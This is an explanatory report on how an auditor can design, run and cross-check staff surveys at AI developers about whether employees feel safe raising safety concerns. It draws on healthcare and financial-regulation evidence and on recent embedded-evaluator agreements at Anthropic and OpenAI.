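Some evidence from real workplaces is reassuring. Thompson and Surface (2007), in *Employee Surveys Administered Online*, found that military and civilian workers who completed an online climate survey held broadly similar views to those who did not. But similar average views could still conceal a small group who did not respond because they were afraid.

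### Does surveying people too often put them off?

Survey fatigue is a growing reluctance to answer surveys, or to answer them carefully. Long or frequent surveys could cause it. People are more likely to give up or stop reading closely during a long questionnaire, so questions about raising concerns and retaliation belong near the beginning.

Surveying staff every year doesn't necessarily make them less willing to respond. The NHS has run an annual staff survey since 2003, and its response rate rose by 10 percentage points between 2015 and 2024. But the survey also moved largely online, so the effect of frequency can't be separated from the effect of that change. The NHS results are also weak evidence about a company that surveys its staff every fortnight.

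In the 2000 study, employees who would refuse a survey were more likely to believe that their organisation did not act on survey data. This fits the common claim that inaction on past results does more harm than the number of surveys, but doesn't establish it. Dissatisfied people may think badly of everything their employer does, and the study did not compare inaction with the number of surveys. Spitzmüller and Glenn suggest that researchers examine inaction as a possible cause, but do not present it as a finding.

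A few days before the next survey, an auditor could test part of the claim by sending a random half of staff a short, accurate list of what changed after the last one. A higher response rate in that half would suggest that visible action encourages staff to respond. If nothing changed, the auditor can't run this test, but the lack of change is worth recording.

Repeatedly reminding tired employees to respond may raise the response rate without adding much information. The National Research Council cites a study of two American household surveys in which people who were less likely to respond also gave poorer-quality answers to some questions.

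### People the survey never reaches

A response rate covers only the people on the invitation list. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2026 NHS Staff Survey Sampling Handbook* tells organisations to list the staff they employ on 1 September, so anyone who left in August is missing. It also excludes contractors' staff, employees of wholly owned subsidiaries, most locums (temporary doctors), and anyone on an unpaid career break or off sick for more than a year.

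These rules make organisations easier to compare, but dismissed employees are not the only missing people who may have suffered retaliation:

- A company can punish contractors simply by not renewing their contracts, and it may never have to give a reason.
- Someone on long-term sick leave or a career break may have gone because work became unbearable after they complained.

The handbook does include suspended staff. An AI developer should include them too, since a company could suspend someone for raising a concern.

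People left out of the survey widen the range in the same way as nonrespondents. If the company in the first example has 1,000 current staff, 100 people who left during the year and 150 contractors, the 480 people who said they felt able to raise concerns are 38 per cent of all 1,250 people. The possible range grows from 48–88 per cent to 38–90 per cent.

NHS organisations compile their own lists, and the handbook warns that the coordination centre can't detect every error in the anonymised versions it checks. An auditor should therefore compare the invitation list with payroll and contractor records. It would be better to start an audit with a list of everyone who worked at the company at any time in the past 12 months.

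### How can an auditor check for nonresponse bias?

US government rules call for an analysis of nonresponse bias when a federal survey expects a response rate below 80 per cent, according to the National Research Council. Both of the large staff surveys above would fall below that threshold. *The Reporting of Nonresponse Analyses in Survey Research* (2007) found such an analysis in fewer than a third of survey studies. No single check can establish whether nonresponse has biased the results, and Rogelberg et al. recommend using several.

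The easiest check is to compare response rates by unit and rank. A company-wide rate of 60 per cent might include 65 per cent of product engineers and 25 per cent of safety evaluators. The auditor should then calculate the range of possible results for the evaluators separately and find out whether they were overworked, on leave or suspicious of the survey. Giving each unit its own shared link lets the auditor compare units without identifying anyone, although it can't stop people from answering twice. Blank answers are also informative. Spitzmüller and Glenn suggest that people with very little trust skip the whole survey, while those with slightly more answer it but leave out details that could identify them.

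Comparing early with late responders is an easy way to look for signs of nonresponse bias, but it cannot rule that bias out. If 84 per cent of people who answered in the first week feel able to raise concerns, but only 70 per cent of those who answered in the last week do, the figure may be lower still among people who never answered. Finding no gap proves little, because late responders may have more in common with early responders than with people who never answered.

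Following up nonrespondents gives much stronger evidence. In the first example, the auditor could choose 60 of the 400 nonrespondents at random and make a serious effort to ask each of them two or three questions. Suppose 48 answer, and 26 of them feel able to raise concerns. Depending on the views of the 12 who still don't answer, between 43 and 63 per cent of the 60 feel able. That puts the figure for all staff between 65 and 73 per cent, or about 61 to 78 per cent after allowing for sampling error. The follow-up therefore narrows the range from 40 points to about 17.

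To do this, the auditor needs a record of who has responded, which can be kept separate from the answers. People may also be less frank in a conversation. Spitzmüller and Glenn note that nonrespondents usually blame a lack of time or a lost questionnaire, and are unlikely to tell the research team that they objected to the survey.

Weighting gives more influence to answers from groups with lower response rates. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 staff are engineers. Of the 200 engineers who respond, 70 per cent feel able to raise concerns, compared with 85 per cent of the 400 other respondents. The unweighted result is 80 per cent. Giving engineers half the weight, because they make up half the staff, lowers it to 77.5 per cent. This corrects for the shortage of engineers among respondents, but assumes that the 300 engineers who didn't respond feel the same as the 200 who did. Weighting could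 not fix the surveys of volunteering, because volunteers were more likely to respond even within each demographic group.

Some people who respond give almost no information because they straight-line, choosing the same answer for every item, often without reading the items. A contented employee might sincerely choose "strongly agree" six times, so the auditor should discount only straight-liners who also finished implausibly fast or contradicted themselves. If 60 of the 480 favourable answers in the first example came from such people, removing them would lower the result from 80 to 78 per cent and the bottom of the range from 48 to 42 per cent.

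Exit surveys can reach some of the people who have left. A company's own exit survey is a poor source, because someone who needs a reference or a severance payment has good reason not to criticize the company. The auditor should contact leavers at a personal address a few months after they leave, with written confirmation from the company that no agreement prevents them from answering. If 30 of 100 leavers respond and 4 say the company pushed them out for raising a concern, the auditor has 4 cases to investigate that a survey of current staff would have missed, and there may be more among the 70 who did not respond.

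## Who should run the survey and see the raw responses?

The auditor should choose the questions, and an organisation that the company doesn't control should collect and hold the answers. The company should receive only a summary. The auditor also needs the raw responses, meaning each person's answers before anyone averages or hides them, but should get them only if staff knew when they answered that the auditor could see them.

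### Four ways to run a survey

| Who runs it | Who chooses questions and timing | Who holds the raw responses | What the company can influence | What the auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, which gives the auditor a summary | The company | The company | Questions, dates, invitation list, groups, calculations and which results the auditor sees | Little, except whether the summary contradicts itself |
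| A vendor paid by the company | The company, often from the vendor's standard list | The vendor, on the company's terms | Almost as much, though it would be harder to alter answers | Response counts and calculations, if the company lets the vendor share them |
| The auditor | The auditor | The auditor or its contractor | The staff list, and what managers tell their teams | Almost everything except whether people answered frankly |
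| A regulator | The regulator | The regulator | The staff list, and what managers tell their teams | Only what the regulator shares |

Under all four arrangements, managers can coach their teams on how to answer. To look for coaching, the auditor can end the survey with "Has anyone suggested how you should answer?" and compare the replies across departments.

A company that holds several sets of results can show the auditor only the best ones. Suppose it surveys 200 people every quarter, and the share of all staff who feel able to raise concerns stays at 70 per cent all year. Chance alone would typically lift the best of the four results to about 73 per cent, so showing the auditor only that quarter would gain the company about 3 points. It could gain much more if staff's views change during the year, for example by withholding the survey that followed a disputed release.

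Using a vendor makes it harder to tamper with the answers, but the personnel department usually hires the vendor and decides whether to renew its contract. The auditor can rely more on the results if a board committee signs the contract instead and the contract lets the auditor question the vendor without the company's permission. The auditor could also submit a few test answers through dummy invitations, check that they reach the final file unchanged, and then remove them.

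### A company-run survey at Anthropic

Anthropic has already used a staff survey as safety evidence, although it was about a model's abilities and not about speaking up. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

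- It began by telling staff that their answers were one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level.
- The heading above the most important question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 per cent.
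- Five people gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message to clarify what they meant.

Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) pointed out in its original review that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

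METR could find these problems because Anthropic gave it the questions and answered its queries. However, it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it couldn't check.

This kind of follow-up would do much more damage in a speak-up survey. If an employee says they fear retaliation and then gets a message asking whether they meant it, they learn that the company knows who they are and wants a different answer.

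### Surveys by industry bodies and regulators

Britain's Financial Services Culture Board, originally called the Banking Standards Board, ran an annual staff survey at its member banks and building societies. The firms funded the board, but it used a common questionnaire, so no firm could drop an awkward question. Among other things, the board asked staff whether they would worry about negative consequences if they raised concerns. Each firm received its own results with a comparison against its peers, but the public saw figures only for the members as a group. Customers and investors therefore couldn't tell which firms had staff who worried about speaking up. Membership was voluntary, and the board has since closed.

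The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, wrote its own risk culture survey. It tried it on a group of general insurers in 2021 before extending it to banks. APRA also compares institutions with their peers and publishes general findings. Because APRA has legal powers over the firms, its supervisors can investigate a poor result without the firm's consent.

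The Dutch central bank has examined behaviour and culture at financial firms since about 2011, with a team that includes organisational psychologists. The team uses questionnaires, reads documents, interviews staff and sits in on board meetings, where it can see whether anyone challenges the chief executive. Directors may behave better with a supervisor in the room, and the method takes too much time to use on every firm every year.

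The US Energy Department's experience illustrates the risk of letting contractors assess themselves. In 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal watchdog, concluded that managers' behaviour at the waste treatment plant at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State, was deterring people from reporting technical safety concerns. The department's independent oversight office examined the plant through interviews, focus groups, observation and a survey, and in 2012 it also found serious problems. The department then had contractors across its sites assess whether their own staff could raise concerns. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, criticised the methods used and warned that the results might overstate how open the sites were.

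One advantage of a regulator's survey is that every AI developer would have to answer the same questions at about the same time. But employees might worry that a frank answer could lead to an investigation or a fine, and freedom of information laws could expose the results. No regulator is known to run such a survey at AI developers, so for now the realistic options are the company, its vendor and an outside auditor.

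### What raw responses reveal, and the promise they can break

An auditor who has the raw responses can check how the company reached its headline figure. Suppose 400 people answer a question about whether they could safely raise a concern, and 240 say yes, 60 say no and 100 say they don't know. The company could leave out the "don't know" answers and report that 80 per cent feel safe. The auditor, counting all 400 answers, would get 60 per cent. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but someone who reads only the summary wouldn't see the 60 per cent figure.

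Raw responses, unlike a summary, also let the auditor look for departments where several people gave very unfavourable answers, including departments that the company merged with others before reporting.

If the survey invitation promised that only the vendor would see individual answers, the company breaks that promise by later giving the file to an auditor, even if the auditor never identifies anyone. Some employees might have answered differently, or not at all, if they had known an auditor would see their answers.

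The simplest solution is to tell staff in advance who could see their answers. The invitation could say: "The auditor will receive individual answers without names. Nobody at the company will see them. A court could order the auditor to hand them over." The last sentence may put some people off, but the auditor should not leave it out.

A third party, such as a university or a survey firm that does no other work for the company, could hold the records. Its contract should forbid it to give the company individual answers or to change any answers at the request of the company or the auditor. If the third party also keeps the list of who has responded, the auditor can arrange reminders without knowing who gave which answers.

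The auditor may not need a copy of the file. Government statistical agencies often let researchers analyse sensitive records only inside a secure computer system, and staff check that no result covers too small a group before releasing it. An auditor could work the same way, with the third party logging every query. This limits the damage if the auditor loses a laptop or receives a legal demand. For old surveys with stricter confidentiality promises, the vendor can run the auditor's calculations and return only results for groups above the promised minimum size.

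None of this would stop a company from dropping a question or moving the survey to a better month. For that, the auditor and the company should agree the following before the survey opens and leave a dated copy with the third party:

- the exact questions and response options
- the invitation list and the groups for reporting
- the main calculations, including how to treat "don't know" and blank answers
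- a two-month period within which the auditor picks the starting date

The company should be able to object to a survey date, for example because it falls during an emergency. But it should have to give its reason in writing, and the auditor should report any delay.

### Data protection law and litigation

European and British data protection law covers answers that someone can link to a person, so it applies to a confidential survey but not to a truly anonymous one. Staff have a right to know who will receive their data, and an employer can't freely reuse answers for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Questions about health, ethnicity or union membership need extra justification. California's privacy law has also covered employees' data since 2023, which matters because many AI developers are based there.

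In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a very similar transfer in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded comments are not always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the writers. But the board still had to tell the writers about the recipient when it collected their comments, because the board itself could identify them. The case concerned privacy rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble those for companies. A developer that plans to send coded answers to an auditor should therefore name the auditor in the survey invitation, even if the auditor will never have the key to the codes.

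Lawsuits are harder to plan for, and a court order may override a promise of confidentiality. In an American civil case, the other side can demand relevant documents from the company and subpoena a vendor or auditor. A dismissed employee who claims retaliation would have good reason to ask for survey answers from their old department. The company's lawyers might also want those answers, to find out who supported the claim. For example, researchers at Boston College promised confidentiality to former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland who gave recorded interviews, but American courts ordered the college to hand over some of the recordings for a British police investigation.

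An anonymous survey protects respondents best. For a confidential survey, the third party can delete the link between names and answers on a date announced in advance, such as 30 days after the survey closes. It may have to keep the link if a lawsuit is likely, since destroying evidence can bring serious penalties.

A company might also ask its lawyers to commission the survey so that it can claim legal privilege and refuse to disclose the results to an auditor or a court. The auditor should ask whether lawyers commissioned any staff surveys during the period, even if the company won't share the results.

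### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could make an independent survey easier to run. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff do.

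*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. It withholds a few categories of material, including customer data, details of model architecture and anything covered by legal privilege, which could include a survey commissioned by lawyers. METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in predefined categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR is allowed to disclose how much access it actually had.

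METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an evaluator can learn a lot inside a company but may be able to publish little of it. METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access to internal records and interviewed researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a broader right than the October terms describe. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

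Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which at least tells readers how much they are taking on trust.

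That reason for redaction would rarely apply to a speak-up survey. Learning that, say, a third of Anthropic's safety evaluators fear retaliation wouldn't help a rival train a better model. An auditor could therefore ask for a term that protects individuals' identities but doesn't let the company redact overall survey results.

METR's evidence included informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which employees voted with emoji on how much AI had sped up their own work. The average answer was a factor of about 12, while METR estimated overall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The format would be useless for measuring fear, because Slack normally shows who chose each emoji.

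### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

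Apollo's rules on talking to employees would make a survey difficult. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak to the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is afraid of their director is unlikely to talk to the assessors on that condition. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

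OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected the relationships to deepen. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Apollo might also be unable to publish the results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable way to keep a misunderstanding about a training run out of a report. But if survey answers counted as discussions, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to report that 40 of 100 employees feared retaliation, because nobody can independently establish what 40 people feel. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

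Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. OpenAI decides how much access to give and can request redactions, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same right would be very useful for a survey, because the auditor could tell directors which department's staff were frightened without naming the department in public.

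None of these arrangements, as publicly described, includes a staff survey about raising concerns. Anthropic's terms come closest to allowing one, because employees can talk freely to METR and METR can publish without approval. But METR's team is there to assess risks, incidents and safeguards, and it would still need Anthropic's agreement to invite every employee to take part. METR should run the survey outside the company's systems, since staff may assume their employer can monitor anything on a company laptop.

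There is a good case for adding a survey. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access partly because many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself. One such norm is whether engineers report a skipped test.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR also had only about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of its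 funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave.

Some of these criticisms have partial answers. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. 春夏冬 describes those terms as part of an enforceable contract, and they separate the six evaluators' work from the rest of METR. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has said the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, and it aims to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace.

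METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than any of these terms. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees at a time when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. In October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to write either. Still, readers can't know what a friendly relationship might lead an evaluator to leave out.

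Social ties between evaluators and company staff matter more for a speak-up survey than for a test of a model. An employee may hesitate to describe a frightening director to someone who might meet that director at a party. The evaluators could reduce this problem by having a separate organisation collect the answers and keeping anyone with close friends at the company away from the raw responses.

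Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that evidence about risk should be public. Publishing all the survey answers would expose the people who gave them. But an auditor can publish the questionnaire, the dates, the response rates, the calculations and a list of everything the company removed, so that outsiders can judge the method without seeing the answers.

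OpenAI's agreements are pilots, and Mowshowitz thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If it includes a staff survey, the agreement should let Transluce contact every employee without prior approval and publish overall results without OpenAI's confirmation.

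## How should survey results be checked against channel data and other evidence?

An auditor should compare employees' survey answers with the reports made through the company's channels, then explain any large difference by reading files and interviewing people. The number of reports means little by itself, because it can rise when there are more problems or when people are more willing to report them.

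### Why better-led hospital units had more recorded errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership had more drug errors on record, although she had expected them to make fewer. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, counting those that harmed a patient or could have. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

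Units where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates (a correlation of .74). Error rates had almost the same correlation with good relationships in the unit and with the unit's perceived performance. Adjusting for the severity of patients' illness made the association slightly stronger, so sicker patients didn't explain it.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Her best evidence came from separating errors by how investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at .79 with coaching, while errors that also showed up in the charts correlated at .31, which was not significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates,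 apart from one unit.

With eight units, a correlation of .74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about .95. The correlation between the survey's direct measure of willingness to report and the error rate was .55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate how many errors people made from how many came to light.

An auditor can still use her method of looking for the same problems in two ways, only one of which depended on staff coming forward. At an AI developer, the other might be to search engineering records for skipped tests.

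Such a search can show that a register is almost useless. *Nurses' Perception of Patient Safety Culture in a Referral Hospital* reports 214 adverse events related to nursing care at a hospital in Valencia, Spain, none of which appeared in the official registry.

### When more reports do mean more harm

A high count isn't always a good sign, even given Edmondson's result. *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, the study of a Japanese university hospital, found that departments with higher psychological safety had fewer reported incidents per staff member (standardised coefficient −.67).

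One possible reason for the difference is that the Japanese study counted only incidents that affected a patient, not near misses. Staff can hide a near miss more easily than an injury to a patient. Staff at the hospital were also already in the habit of reporting incidents. If staff report nearly all harmful incidents, the count mostly measures harm. However, the incidents came before the survey, so a bad run of them could have made staff feel less safe.

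Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, reviewed nine studies and reached no clear conclusion. Five found a significant relationship between the two, but not always in the same direction. In a study of a radiation oncology department, physicians had the highest psychological safety, yet professions with lower psychological safety were more likely to use the reporting system. Perhaps physicians could fix a problem themselves without filing a report. Senior researchers at an AI developer might do the same.

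### Reporting rates and staff surveys in England

Larger studies in England support a weak link between good climate scores in surveys and more incident reports. In *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) examined incident reports from all the country's acute hospitals. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in the NHS Staff Survey and had better risk management ratings. Their mortality was not clearly higher or lower.

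Slips, trips and falls also made up a smaller share of reports at hospitals that reported more, which suggests that their staff also reported problems that are less obvious. An auditor should therefore check what is missing from a register. If an AI developer's register is full of system outages, which everyone notices, but has nothing about misreported test results, staff may be reporting only what is safe to report.

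*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* compared hospitals' reporting rates with the share of staff who said they had reported an incident in the past month. The two correlated at only .18. This may be partly because the survey counts people while the reporting rate counts reports per 100 admissions, and because each trust had only about 400 survey respondents. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that a survey and an incident register will agree just because both are about reporting.

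The same paper advises against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. The national system received 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and about 1.09 million in a single year by 2013. Reports increased because more hospitals joined the system and staff got used to it, not because hospitals became that much more dangerous. A new channel at an AI developer will probably also receive more reports in its second year than in its first.

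### Guardian cases rose while confidence fell

Case numbers from the speak-up guardians in England's health service form a longer series to compare with percentages from the staff survey, which is held each autumn. The case numbers come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data 25 26 Reference tables* (2026).

| | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
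| Cases raised with guardians | 20,362 | 25,209 | 32,167 | 38,158 | 37,770 |
| Staff who feel safe to speak up about anything | 62.1% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| Staff confident the organisation would address it | 49.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 49.5% | 47.6% |

Cases rose by 85 per cent over the period, while both survey measures fell slightly. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) mentions that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians, which may explain part of the rise. Staff may also have had more to complain about, or may have gone to a guardian because they no longer trusted their manager to act. The most common theme was inappropriate attitudes and behaviour, so the total is a poor measure of how many people reported a danger to patients.

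Guardians received 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, compared with 18,163 in the same months of 2024. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) took this as a sign that workers were still willing to raise concerns. That may be right, but a steady count can't establish it, because the count would also stay the same if staff had 10 per cent more concerns and were about 9 per cent less likely to raise each one.

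Figures for the next few years will be harder to compare with earlier ones. The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026, and NHS England took over data collection. According to Patient Safety Learning, NHS England will collect figures only from trusts and the boards that plan local services, and has paused collection from primary care and independent providers. The national total could therefore fall even if nobody becomes less willing to speak up. An auditor who sees a sudden change in a company's channel data should ask whether the company changed what it counts.

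### Four combinations of climate and reports

A survey result and a report count together narrow the possibilities, but each combination still has several explanations.

| Survey climate | Reports | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Many | Staff trust the channel. Or the company has many problems. Or a few people file most of the reports. | Sort the reports by seriousness and source, and check whether the company fixed the problems. |
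| Good | Few | Staff see few problems, or settle them with their managers. Or frightened staff gave safe answers. | Find known problems in engineering records, then check who knew and whether they told anyone. |
| Poor | Many | Staff trust the channel but not their managers. Or people reported problems and then suffered or heard nothing. | Compare named with anonymous reports, and ask people who reported what happened next. |
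| Poor | Few | Fear or resignation keeps people quiet. Or staff go to a regulator or journalist instead. Or the low scores are about something else, such as a reorganisation. | Interview staff and leavers away from the company, and look for complaints made outside it. |

An auditor should be most careful when the survey shows a good climate and employees have filed few reports, because companies most want this result and it is the easiest to accept without further work. Suppose the auditor finds 20 flawed safety tests in the engineering records, and for 15 of them, at least one employee knew about the flaw before the company discovered it. The good survey result is believable if employees had raised 12 of those 15 flaws, but not if they had raised only two.

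A poor climate with many reports can be less worrying than it looks. For example, a company that has just replaced a bad director may receive a backlog of old complaints while staff are still wary. The dates of the events in the reports would show whether they happened before the change.

Judging whether a company has received "many" or "few" reports also requires a point of comparison. There is no agreed reporting rate for AI developers, and a company with 5,000 staff should receive more reports than one with 500. The most useful comparison is with the number of staff who say they had a serious concern, which is why the survey should include questions about such experiences.

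### Reconciling the survey with the register

Suppose a company has 500 staff. Of the 400 who answer the survey, 60 say they had a serious safety concern in the past 12 months, and 36 of those say they reported it through a formal channel. The company's register lists 9 reports for the same period.

It would be a mistake to announce that 27 reports have gone missing, because the survey counts people and the register counts reports. There are at least five possible explanations for the gap:

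- **Definitions:** Some people may think that telling their manager is a formal report. The company may also have filed some safety concerns as personnel complaints. The auditor can ask respondents exactly whom they told, and read the personnel register as well as the safety one.
- **Shared reports:** Several people may have signed one report, or one person may have reported on behalf of a group. The files should contain the names, and interviews can bring out people who contributed without signing.
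- **Time periods:** People often remember events as more recent than they were. A question about the month would help, as would checking the register for the previous year.
- **Unlogged reports:** Someone may have received a concern and never recorded it. The auditor can compare the register with the hotline provider's call log, the mailbox of each designated officer and the board secretary's correspondence. Gaps in the register's numbering may point to deleted entries.
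- **False answers:** Some respondents may have ticked the wrong box or claimed to have done more than they did. To gauge this, the list of channels could include one that closed before the period began. Anyone who claims to have used it in the past year is mistaken about something.

If the survey is anonymous, the auditor can't approach the 36 people directly, but can invite anyone who used a channel to get in touch and ask them for a copy of their message or the acknowledgement they received. The auditor should request whole sets of records from the company, because asking for "the report that someone in evaluations made in June" would expose the respondent.

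The work might produce this result:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Told only their manager | 8 |
| Used a channel, but before the 12-month period | 5 |
| Put their names to the 9 reports in the register (six people signed one of them) | 14 |
| Each emailed the head of safety, who did not log the message | 6 |
| Unexplained | 3 |
| **Total** | **36** |

The six unlogged emails matter most because the company received 15 reports and recorded 9, so a board that relied on the register would not have known about 40 per cent of them. The auditor should find out what the six emails were about and whether the head of safety acted on them. Eight people told only their managers, which suggests a gap in training, unless the managers promised to pass the concern on and did not.

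The three unexplained answers could be simple errors. If 1 per cent of the 340 respondents without a concern ticked the wrong boxes, that would account for them. However, the table assumes that all 20 people who left a trace in the files answered the survey. At a response rate of 80 per cent, only about 16 of them would have, which would leave 7 answers unexplained instead of 3. The auditor should give both figures.

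The register can also contain more reports than the survey suggests. If it held 30 reports and only 12 respondents said they had used a channel, the extra reports might have come from contractors, leavers, nonrespondents or a few people who each reported several times. Frightened staff might also deny having reported. Comparing the reports with the survey's invitation list would distinguish between some of these explanations.

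### When does one source support another?

In research, triangulation means testing a conclusion against several sources whose errors have different causes. Agreement between two sources is weak evidence if the same thing could have biased both. A frightened employee may hide a concern from the hotline, the survey and an interviewer, so fear alone could make all three results reassuring.

Suppose half of all companies have a serious problem with fear. A survey gives a good result at 90 per cent of healthy companies and 40 per cent of the others, and interviews have the same error rates. A good survey result raises the chance that a company is healthy from 50 to 69 per cent. If the interview errors are unrelated to the survey errors, good interviews raise it further, to 84 per cent. But if staff who hide their fear in the survey always hide it in interviews too, the chance stays at 69 per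 cent.

An auditor can judge whether two sources are independent enough by asking who supplied the information, who collected it, when they recorded it and what they stood to gain. A survey of current staff and a company's register have different weaknesses, but if the personnel department runs both, one manager could make both look better. Pay records are a better check on answers about retaliation, because payroll staff created them for another purpose before anyone planned an audit. Former employees are also useful because they no longer fear losing their jobs, though they may exaggerate out of resentment.

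England's health regulator, the Care Quality Commission, plans to judge whether staff feel safe to raise concerns by combining staff surveys, guardian cases, and conversations with staff and guardians. NHSBT's *FTSU Annual Report 2025*, a board paper from the national blood and transplant service, describes the plan. The three sources all rely on people coming forward or answering frankly. A search for problems that nobody reported would strengthen the method.

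### What to do when sources conflict

When two sources disagree, the auditor should first check that they cover the same people, period and question. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* reports that 98 per cent of survey respondents rated safety as at least "good". Yet of the 18 people who wrote a comment, 17 made a criticism or suggested a change, most often about staffing or communication. These results are compatible, because only 18 per cent of respondents commented, and someone can think a unit is good and still want more nurses. The auditor can use the comments to decide what to investigate and the ratings to judge how widely staff share the dissatisfaction.

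Other conflicts arise because people at different levels of an organisation see different things. For *Building a culture of openness across the healthcare system*, Martin, Chew and colleagues surveyed executives of English health organisations. The response rate was weak, and the executives who replied were largely positive about their organisations' speak-up culture, which contrasted with other evidence. In 88 interviews at six organisations, the researchers found areas at all six that seemed resistant to openness. Some were "fiefdoms", where a dominant person punished dissent and silenced concerns. An executive who didn't know about such an area could believe the organisation was open.

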